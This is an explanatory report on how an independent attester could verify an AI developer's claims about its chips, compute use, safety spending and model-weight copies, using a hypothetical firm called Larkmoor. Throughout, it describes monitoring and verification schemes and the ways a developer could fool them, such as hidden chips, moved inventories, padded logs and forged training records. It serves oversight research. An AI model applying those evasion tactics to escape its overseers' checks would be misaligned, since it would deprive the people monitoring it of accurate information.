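Matching serial numbers to purchase records links a machine in a rack to its purchase. The attester notes the number, finds the supplier's invoice and delivery note, and checks that Larkmoor paid. The number should be read from the chip's own electronics, because a sticker can be removed with a hair dryer and put on another chip. Some mismatches will be innocent, such as when a supplier replaces a faulty chip under warranty and the new chip's number isn't on the original invoice. The method is ready to use wherever suppliers record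 numbers for individual chips as well as for whole servers, but it can't prove that Larkmoor kept a chip after buying it.

For a confirmation, the attester writes to the supplier and the cloud company, and they reply directly to the attester. The supplier should state what it shipped, when and to which address. The cloud company should state which machines Larkmoor may use, for how long, and whether anyone else has a right to them. Attesters can do this today, though a supplier often doesn't know what happens to the machines after it ships them. The person who answers may be part of the deception. One defendant in the server case was a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, so an attester should not simply write to whichever sales executive Larkmoor suggests.

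A supplier may have its own reasons for wanting every chip to be accounted for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs deployed by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion, which it denies. In April its Malaysian landlord ended the firm's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Even if Huang's statement is accurate, an attester would need to know when and where Nvidia counted the chips, and where they went afterwards.

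Power readings cover a whole building at once. With cooling and other equipment, Larkmoor's 60,000 H100s should draw roughly 84 megawatts at full load. If the utility's meter shows 56, the building might contain 40,000 busy chips, or 60,000 of which many are idle. Idle chips are common. The security firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs whose monitoring data anyone could read over the internet, and nearly 60% of them were idle at that moment, though Lava cautions that its snapshot does not represent the industry. The attester can get a better reading by asking Larkmoor to run the same heavy job on every machine for ten minutes and watching the meter rise, although heaters or other equipment could still fake the load. Meters are already in place almost everywhere, and they are better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. For example, a building with a 40-megawatt supply cannot be running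 60,000 H100s at full load.

### Checking location from a distance

Remote checks estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area. A cheat can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank paper on the idea, describes the method as hard to fool, though much less precise than GPS.

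In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose team compared five ways to check where AI chips are. The team wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Video inspections, postal inspections and inventory software did not meet the security criterion. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

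That result is about catching smugglers, where the important question is whether a chip is in the wrong country. An attester at Larkmoor needs finer detail. CSET puts the accuracy of timed signals at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. The signals also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

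Timed signals are also vulnerable to the physical attacks that threaten hardware attestation, because anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could use it to answer from another device at the approved location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a fleet of 100,000 would contain far more GPUs similar enough to be mistaken for each other.

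Nvidia already has a product in this area, called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs a small program on each machine, which reports the fleet's inventory and condition and checks daily that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia supports these signed checks only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so Larkmoor's rented B200s could provide them but its 60,000 H100s could not. The inventory also omits any machine on which the owner has not installed the program. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but the figure is Nvidia's and no outsider has checked it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for GPU-rental companies outside the United States, without giving a start date.

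Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to do so. Rehman points out that periodic on-site audits would satisfy that version without any signal tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

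The chip industry's American trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff had told him, though never in writing, that they could do it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain for its newest chips. The doubts still have some force for older chips, and against an opponent who can take the hardware apart. In any case, the Act concerns chips abroad, so it would not help Larkmoor's attester if Larkmoor's data centre is in Ohio.

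### How many chips to check

An attester cannot open every server in a building with 60,000 chips, and does not have to. Suppose that 1% of the chips on Larkmoor's list, 600 of them, do not exist. If the attester picks one entry at random, the chance that the chip is there is 0.99. The chance that all of 300 randomly chosen chips are there is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

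The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The sample size needed depends on how small a shortfall the attester wants to catch and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 300 would work almost as well for a list of a million chips. Finding a shortfall of 0.1% with the same probability takes a sample of about 3,000. If only an error of 5,000 chips would matter to readers, a sample of 35 is enough.

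If 600 or more chips were missing, the attester would very likely have found at least one missing chip in a sample of 300. A clean sample is therefore evidence that fewer than 600 are missing, but it does not prove that every chip exists. If one of the 300 is missing, the attester can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1.6% of all the chips, or some 950, are missing.

This arithmetic applies when the attester picks chips one by one from the whole list. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would take less time and cover 304 chips, but it would be less likely to reveal a shortfall, because chips tend to go missing a whole server at a time. If 75 of Larkmoor's 7,500 servers are absent, a sample of 38 servers has only about a 32% chance of including at least one of them. The attester would need to visit about 300 servers to raise that chance to 95%.

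The calculation also assumes that the attester recognises a missing chip. If replicas fool the inspectors half the time, the chance that a sample of 300 individual chips exposes the shortfall drops from 95% to about 78%. If the replicas always fool them, the chance is zero however large the sample is.

### Chips that are not on the list

Now suppose that Larkmoor has another 20,000 chips, bought through a subsidiary and kept in a building that is not on its list. The attester draws its sample from the list, so the sample cannot include these chips, whether it has 300 items or 60,000. The attester can find them only through outside records.

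Sales records are the most promising of these. The attester asks chip and server makers for records of everything they have sold to Larkmoor, its subsidiaries and its landlords, and accounts for each item. Suppose the makers' records show 83,000 chips sold to Larkmoor, but Larkmoor lists 80,000 chips as its own. Larkmoor can prove that it returned 1,200 faulty chips and sold 1,000 to another company. The remaining 800 still need an explanation. The job is easier after the first year, because the attester can start with last year's total, add deliveries and subtract disposals.

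Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Very few companies make the chips, covert buildings may be hard to spot, and improvements in distributed training are making it possible to spread one large training run over many smaller sites. Chips are hardest to track after the first sale. Feldgoise notes that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each step. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A developer that wanted to hide chips from an attester could buy through similar intermediaries. Google designs its own accelerators, so an attester who wanted an outside record of them would have to go to the factories that make them.

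Trade documents can help supply the missing information, but they are incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes how C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, traced restricted chips through shipping and procurement records. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are minimums. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values.

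A hidden site with 20,000 H100s would need close to 30 megawatts of electricity, and a supply that large usually requires applications, permits and a substation. The attester can ask utilities for every large connection held by Larkmoor or its landlords and compare the addresses with the list. A developer can evade this check by generating power on site or by renting space in a building that already has a large supply and many other tenants.

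Satellite images show new buildings, substations, gas turbines and rows of cooling equipment. Analysts can use them to estimate how much heat a site could remove, and so roughly how many chips it could run. The images cannot show whether the racks are full or who rents them, or reveal 20,000 chips that Larkmoor has put in an old building with spare cooling.

Filings by landlords, lenders and suppliers sometimes contain details that the developer has left out. A listed cloud company may have to disclose a large customer, and a lender may describe the data centre it has financed, though private companies may not file anything. Combining these details can be slow, as the newsletter capefearadvisors found when it used four other companies' filings to trace the Google chips that Anthropic leases.

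Two unusual sources of evidence appeared in the autumn of 2026. Of the exposed GPUs that Lava found, 4,724 had internet addresses that pointed to China, including 32 B300s, which are subject to strict American export licensing. Lava warned that the traffic might only have been passing through China, and that it had not established any violation. Will Depue, an American researcher, reported that a model's published weights can retain traces of the type of GPU that generated their random starting values. Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* reports that his method identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. If the method holds up, an attester could use it to challenge a developer that denied having used a certain chip. It would not show how many of those chips there were, or whether the developer had only rented one briefly.

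### One cluster, two claimants

Larkmoor's cloud company also publishes a total, and it includes the 30,000 machines that Larkmoor leases. Both totals may be accurate, because the cloud company owns the machines and Larkmoor has the sole right to use them. But a foreign government that added the two totals together would count those machines twice and overestimate how much compute the country has.

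The remedy is to report ownership and use in separate columns. Each chip then has one owner and, at any given moment, one company entitled to use it. Readers can add up figures within a column but not across the two. To estimate a country's total stock, they would add up the ownership column for the chips located there, and to see who could train a large model, they would look at the use column. If Larkmoor's cloud company has pledged the chips to a bank, the bank's claim changes neither column.

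The 10,000 reserved chips fit this scheme less well, because Larkmoor has been promised capacity rather than particular machines. The cloud company may let others use the capacity until Larkmoor asks for it, and may have promised more than it has. Suppose it has 50,000 chips for such customers and has sold reservations for 60,000. Each customer's attester could confirm a genuine contract, but the customers could not all use their chips at once. Larkmoor's attester has no right to read the other customers' contracts, but an attester working for the cloud company could read them all and report whether the reservations exceeded the working chips. Without such a report, reserved capacity should have its own line and not count toward any total for chips in use.

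### Chips that move around the count date

Suppose Larkmoor has two data centres 12 miles apart. The attester counts the chips at the northern site on 30 December. That night lorries take 5,000 of them south, and on 2 January the attester counts them again at the southern site. Both counts are correct, but the total is 5,000 too high. Timed signals would not expose the move, because the sites are too close together.

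Counting both sites at the same hour, or halting all shipments until the attester has finished, would prevent this. If neither is practical, the attester can record serial numbers at both sites and look for duplicates. Reading the numbers electronically from every chip on the network is much faster than opening servers, and Larkmoor could not defeat it by swapping stickers. The attester should also examine shipping records for about a week on either side of 31 December. This will also reveal honest undercounts, such as a consignment that was in transit on the night of the count and appears in neither total.

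A developer under a legal limit on compute would do the opposite, sending 5,000 chips away before the count and bringing them back afterwards. No serial number would appear twice, and the chips on site would match a list that omitted the 5,000. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras to check that declared chips stay in place, but the cameras would record the removal only if they were running before the chips left. Electricity records for the surrounding weeks may also help. If a site normally draws 84 megawatts but drops to 77 for the three days around every count, inspectors would have reason to ask why, although the machines may just have been idle while staff were on holiday.

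## How compute is used, and how much goes to safety

Larkmoor can prove that it has 100,000 running chips without showing what it does with them. In compute accounting, the attester checks this by starting with the total time the chips were available, subtracting the time spent on every use the company can document, and asking about the rest.

Suppose the period is a quarter of 90 days. A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, so Larkmoor had 216 million of them:

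| | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity available | 216.0 | 100% |
| Training new models | 75.6 | 35% |
| Serving customers | 64.8 | 30% |
| Research experiments | 43.2 | 20% |
| Idle or under repair | 21.6 | 10% |
| Residual | 10.8 | 5% |

The attester needs separate evidence for each line. For training and research, it can use logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips and records who submitted them. The hours spent on serving should be consistent with the amount of text Larkmoor billed its customers for. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so the electricity readings should fall when the logs show idle chips.

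The residual of 10.8 million chip-hours may have an innocent explanation, such as poorly logged crashed jobs, or it could be a training run that Larkmoor chose not to record. Readers will differ on how large a residual is acceptable, but they can judge it only if Larkmoor publishes it separately instead of spreading it over the other lines.

### From chip-hours to operations

The EU's AI Act measures compute in operations instead of hours, with a threshold of about 10^25 training operations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that regulators depend on developers to report how many operations they used.

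To convert hours into operations, the attester needs the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they actually reached. For simplicity, treat all of Larkmoor's chips as H100s with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and assume they averaged 40% of it over the quarter. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total in floating-point operations (FLOP) is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

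If the true utilisation was 42%, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 higher, which is more than the EU's threshold. An attester who knew the utilisation only to within two percentage points therefore could not rule out a hidden training run large enough to bring a model under the stricter rules. A run that used the 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours at 40% utilisation would be the same size.

An error of two percentage points is small for a measurement of utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Meta's engineers also saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day when they trained Llama 3.

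The criteria should also specify which definition of utilisation applies. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result. Hardware utilisation includes these repeats and model utilisation leaves them out, so Larkmoor could honestly report two different percentages for the same work.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting without trusting the developer's own utilisation figure. The simplest is to assume that the developer worked efficiently. For example, if Larkmoor's training took 1.09 × 10^26 operations and 75.6 million chip-hours, its utilisation was 40%. If the attester thinks a good team could have reached 45% on the same machines, the work needed only about 67 million chip-hours, and Larkmoor has to explain the other 8 million. This stops a company from understating its efficiency and using the spare chip-hours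 for something else, but it also casts suspicion on an honest company whose engineers are inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic efficiency target, and even helping inefficient developers to reach it.

Alternatively, the attester can estimate the operations from the chips' power consumption, but the relationship between the two depends on the type of arithmetic, the temperature, and how much time the chips spend moving data. The last option is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. A developer might get around this by running the job in fewer chip-hours while preserving the pattern. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how feasible that is.

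### Declared and undeclared uses

A reconciliation can balance even when it is false, because Larkmoor could record a secret training run under "research experiments" or carry it out on chips the attester doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues divide the problem according to whether the developer has declared the use. Someone has to check that the developer used the compute as declared, and then that this work complied with the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared uses by looking for unreported work on known chips and for chips that nobody has reported.

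Compute accounting helps find unreported work on known chips, but sales records and grid connections are better ways to find unknown chips. Baker and colleagues treat a system of checks as roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. An attester who studied Larkmoor's training logs for months but never looked for other buildings would have wasted much of the effort.

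Baker and colleagues wrote their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, and it had not been peer reviewed. It considers rival governments checking each other, and only covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Larkmoor's attester has an easier job in one respect, because Larkmoor has agreed to the examination, but the attester doesn't have the intelligence services that a government has.

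### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four parts of the problem, so if one failed, the others could still cover it.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the models, code and data they process | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and some flaws are permanent | Some chips have them, but they are probably not robust |
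| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers | The best places to tap are inside proprietary hardware | Suitable taps and methods of analysis still need development |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power and other signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Estimates made from outside the chip are imprecise | Simple meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
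| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report false declarations in private | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalties | Ready |
| Interviews | Staff answer agreed questions, and their answers may conflict | Some people lie well | Relatively simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings | Governments already do this |

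Security features inside the chips would give the most direct view of what the chips do, but they are the hardest to repair. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. If a flaw is in the silicon, the owner may have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

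Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing machines and design them purely for security. However, a small margin of error might require one device per chip, or millions across the industry. One per rack would be much cheaper but much less precise. The developer would also want proof that the devices weren't being used to spy on it, so both sides would have to inspect them.

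The layers that rely on people are the least technical and the most useful to Larkmoor's attester today. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and it is hard to keep a secret among so many people. The attester could pick 30 engineers at random, show each the parts of the declaration that concern their work, and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a range of employees to visit the verifier's office regularly, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone as a whistleblower.

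Interviews have limits too. Larkmoor might restrict a secret project to a few loyal people who never appear on the interview list, and fewer people may need to know as AI systems take over more of the engineering. But even a small conspiracy would need someone to alter the logs or tamper with a meter, and each extra accomplice might talk. Interviews therefore make the technical checks harder to defeat, as well as producing evidence of their own.

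### Checking that a training run took place

Scheduler logs show that a job called "training" ran, but Larkmoor controls the logs. Researchers have proposed several ways to check the training itself.

The most developed idea is for the attester to repeat part of the training, an approach called proof of learning or proof of training. Larkmoor keeps its code, its data and a series of checkpoints. The attester picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result matches the later one. To protect Larkmoor's secrets, this could happen on a "trusted cluster", where the attester supplies and guards the computers and Larkmoor controls what information leaves it.

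Suppose Larkmoor's 75.6 million chip-hours went into one run with 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and the attester repeats 30 of them. If Larkmoor invented 10% of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%. Repeating the 30 segments would take 3% of the original compute, or around 3,100 chips for a month. Ten times as many checkpoints would cut this to 0.3%, because each segment would be shorter, but would require more storage. Each saved copy of the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes.

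A random sample is weak against a developer that joins records from two different runs. Only the segment at the join is false, and a sample of 30 out of 1,000 segments has only a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues instead recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Larkmoor could also write "training" code that copies prepared weights into place, so the attester has to inspect the code as well as run it. Requiring the developer to use the training data in a random order defeats several other tricks, but it doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data along the way. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

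Rerunning an honest developer's computation may not give exactly the same result, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the attester has to allow some tolerance. In some experiments, these random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Re-running a segment shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but not how many times Larkmoor did that work. A company that wanted to hide how it used some of its compute hours could claim to have run the same job twice, or add calculations to its code that don't affect the model. The attester would have to search for near-duplicate jobs and for operations whose results are never used. Baker and colleagues consider the added calculations harder to detect.

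Network monitoring compares the traffic inside a data centre with what the declared job should produce. Chips that are training one model together regularly exchange updates to the weights, which creates a different traffic pattern from serving customers. A device that taps the connections between servers might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to either keep only a sample or analyse the data immediately. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but traffic there runs to terabytes a second over proprietary links. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer also has to share the keys on equipment that it supervises. Baker and colleagues say the central task, proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code, is unsolved.

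A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for zero-knowledge proofs of training in June 2026. Before training, the developer publishes digital fingerprints of the model's design, the data and the initial weights. During training, the chips fingerprint their intermediate results, and taps fingerprint the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps to challenge. The developer re-runs them and proves that the promised procedure produces those fingerprints, without showing the auditor the model or the data.

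Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. They cite an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times for such proofs. The new figure excludes the cost of generating the proofs when an auditor asks for them. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give identical results every time. They estimated that part from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, which is far smaller than a frontier run. One common way of splitting a large model across chips would lose 64–89% of its communication bandwidth until someone writes better software.

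The design also covers only "dense" models, which use all their weights for every word, and only the first stage of their training. It does not yet cover models that activate a fraction of their weights at a time or reinforcement learning, both of which frontier developers increasingly rely on, or training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 problems to solve first, so Larkmoor's attester should not count on it before mid-2029. Until then, the reconciliation will rely mostly on logs, bills, meters and interviews.

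### Anthropic's split, in dollars

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 breaks down its compute in dollars. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and about $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving took at most 27% of the compute bill, down from 44% a year earlier. It also estimates that free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million more, and that at least $5.93 billion was left for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

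Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Reuters drew on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus.

A split in dollars only roughly indicates the split in chip-hours. Anthropic uses four families of chips at different prices, and when customer demand exceeds its capacity, it buys extra short-term capacity, which usually costs more. If it used the expensive capacity mainly to serve customers, serving them took a smaller share of chip-hours than of spending.

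Financial accounts also have no residual, because Anthropic has to record every dollar it spends somewhere. The cost of an idle chip therefore ends up under serving, research or another heading. An auditor could confirm the $8.95 billion exactly without learning that a tenth of the chips were idle, or that someone had used them for an undeclared job.

Anthropic does not disclose how it split the $5.93 billion among training, research and internal use, and it gives no figure for safety. The omission matters because the company says that customers' demand has consistently exceeded its supply, which would mean it could have sold every chip-hour it used for safety experiments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the document. That is one commentator's reading of a text meant for investors, but readers have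 no figure to test it against.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter, and they routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's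 share at 1–2%, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Six anonymous sources and one named source make a strong case that the team was short of compute, but their accounts do not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was so loosely worded. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement gives this some support, since it said many teams would contribute. But it also said the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than "safety". One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever clearly specified how to calculate the 20%.

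To see how much leeway this leaves, suppose Larkmoor makes the same promise when it has 100,000 chips, and its fleet then doubles every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth year. A chip-year is one chip used for a year.

| What "20%" might mean | Chip-years owed over four years |
|---|---|
| 5% of the original fleet each year | 20,000 |
| 20% of the original fleet each year | 80,000 |
| 20% of the whole fleet each year, as it grows | 300,000 |

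The largest amount is 15 times the smallest. OpenAI's wording, "secured to date", suggests a share of the compute it had when it made the pledge, although many readers took it to mean a share of all its compute. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, still summarises the pledge as a team and 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. This summary omits the cutoff date and the four-year period, and the team no longer exists.

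"Secured" is also ambiguous, since Larkmoor could count only the chips it is running or include those it has ordered. The schedule is unspecified too. Under the least demanding reading, Larkmoor could give safety nothing for three years and then 20,000 of its 800,000 chips (2.5%) in the fourth. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so in late 2026 it could still argue that the deadline has not passed.

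No attester could have reached a conclusion on this promise, because the criteria that ISAE 3000 requires were missing. If an attester had set the criteria afterwards, that choice would have determined the conclusion.

### A pledge that an attester could check

Larkmoor could promise something more definite:

> In each quarter of 2027, at least 10% of the chip-hours we use for training and research will go to projects that were on our safety register when the quarter began.

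In the quarter above, training and research took 118.8 million chip-hours, so Larkmoor would have to devote about 11.9 million to safety. The unit, baseline and deadline are clear, and the company cannot put everything off until the last year. An attester can compare the register with the scheduler's logs. If the projects are confidential, Larkmoor could publish the categories and totals and show the full list only to the attester.

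The register is the weak point. Suppose Larkmoor uses 4 million chip-hours a quarter for experiments to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, and another 9 million to train its models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This training does make the models safer, but customers also want it, and Larkmoor would have done it without any pledge. By adding it to the register, the company reaches 13 million chip-hours and keeps its promise without changing anything. The attester could trace every chip-hour and would have to conclude that the claim was fairly stated.

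Excluding all work with commercial value from the safety figures would be too strict, because it would leave out much useful safety research. Larkmoor could instead report one line for projects whose main purpose is safety and another for projects that also improve the product. It could add a third for work that the law requires. It should also recalculate the previous year's figures under the same definitions, which would show that the 9 million chip-hours were not new. If the company changes a definition during the year, it should publish the total under both the old and new definitions.

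The attester can then test a sample of individual jobs. For each, it would ask what purpose the staff recorded before the job started, who requested it and who used the results. An accountant can check that the records agree, but it takes a machine-learning specialist to judge whether an experiment really concerned deception. The specialist should also look for the kinds of padding that Baker and colleagues describe. A company short of its target in the last week of a quarter could run the same safety test a thousand times. Neither the accountant nor the specialist can determine how much the compute improved safety, because a brilliant experiment may need far less compute than a poor one.

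Kahn's account suggests it is also worth reporting how many requests for compute the safety staff made and how many the company refused or delayed. A low total may be harmless if the staff got everything they asked for, and a high one means less if they could use the chips only when no product team wanted them. Staff might not make requests they expect to fail, so the attester should ask them in private whether they held any back.

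Developers can promise resources other than compute. thezvi notes that Anthropic has committed in its prospectus to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, although its broader measures to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry. An attester could check whether the evaluators are in place and what they can see. The pledge covers access but does not commit the company to any amount of compute, money or insurance.

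To check a pledge of money, the attester should look at what the company has spent, because the company can cancel a budget. Money held in a separate account that requires an outsider's signature for withdrawals would be stronger evidence than a line in a spreadsheet. Staff counts need a rule for people who divide their time, or the company could count one engineer toward both safety and product development. To check insurance, the attester would read the policy for its limit, expiry date and exclusions, and ask the insurer whether Larkmoor had paid the premium. A $1 billion policy that excludes harm caused by AI models would be of little use to people harmed by them, and a policy from an insurer that Larkmoor owns might leave most of the risk with Larkmoor.

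## Which copies of the model weights exist, and how they are protected

A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory of the weights would not reveal the theft. A count of chips can reveal a theft because the stolen chips are missing, and nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to look for a similar shortfall.

An attester can confirm that a particular copy of the weights exists and is unaltered, but no search could rule out other copies, since Larkmoor's 810-gigabyte model would fit on a pocket-sized drive. To assess whether other copies exist, the attester has to test the controls meant to prevent copying, and readers have to judge how effective those controls are.

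*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Outsiders learned of both leaks because somebody posted the weights online. A thief who wanted to use a model secretly would not do that, so the true number of leaks may be higher.

### What belongs on the list

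Larkmoor might describe itself as having one model. But its last training run saved a checkpoint after each of 1,000 segments, and if the company kept them all, they fill 810 terabytes. A full inventory has several kinds of entry, and each is easy to leave out:

| Kind of copy | Why an inventory might miss it |
|---|---|
| Finished model | Every server that answers customers loads its own copy into memory |
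| Checkpoints | Training software saves them automatically, and old ones may stay on disk for years |
| Fine-tuned variants (models trained further on a smaller set of examples) | A team may save only the changes, in a small file that looks unimportant |
| Compressed versions | Engineers round the weights to save memory, which changes the size of the file |
| Internal models | They have no public name, though they may be more capable than anything on sale |
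| Backups | Backup software copies whole disks, whatever is on them |
| Copies held by partners and customers | They are on machines that Larkmoor cannot search |

Larkmoor also has to define "copy". Suppose 30,000 of its H100s are serving customers, in servers of eight that each hold a compressed version of the model. That makes 3,750 copies in memory, and the number changes whenever a server restarts. Readers would learn more from a list of the stored files, showing which groups of servers are allowed to load each one, than from that count.

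RAND divides the places where a company has to protect its weights into five categories: training, research, the company's own use of its models, the public service, and sites where another organisation runs the model. An attester could use these as a checklist and ask each team which copies it keeps. Research copies are likely to be the hardest to track. RAND accepts that even a company with sound basic security may have untracked copies on its network, because researchers move weights to other servers to work on them. It asks such a company either to block copies that break its rules or to search for them regularly. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

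Stray copies are a security problem as well as a record-keeping one. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding a copy that the company guards less well than the original.

To find copies missing from the inventory, the attester should start with records kept for other purposes. Larkmoor's storage bills would show 810 terabytes of old checkpoints. The backup software keeps its own catalogue, and network records show large transfers between buildings. A search for very large files would find copies made carelessly, but an employee could hide one by encrypting it and splitting it into a thousand pieces.

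Other copies are outside the company. A cloud company that sells access to Larkmoor's model has the weights on its own machines, and a bank or government department may run the model in its own data centre. If the contracts do not let Larkmoor's attester inspect these copies, the attester has to rely on a report from the partner's own attester or say that the conclusion does not cover them. Leaving them out would be serious, because both leaks that RAND cites seem to have begun with outsiders who had legitimate access. Meta had shared LLaMA with researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. A lender with a claim on the weights would also want a list of the partners that hold copies.

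### Hashes, logs and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns Larkmoor's 810 gigabytes into 64 characters. If anybody changes a single weight, the hash is completely different. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so Larkmoor could publish the hashes of its models without helping a thief.

If the attester calculates the hash of the finished model in December and again in March, and the hashes match, the file has not changed. The attester should use its own hashing software, because Larkmoor's could print whatever the company wanted. The attester should also load the file and ask the model some questions to check that it works, since even a file of random numbers has a hash.

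Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but a copy of a model can have a different hash from the original. Compressing a model changes its hash but leaves most of its abilities intact, and a thief could change the hash by altering one unimportant weight. An attester who searched Larkmoor's network only for known hashes would therefore miss every compressed or slightly edited copy.

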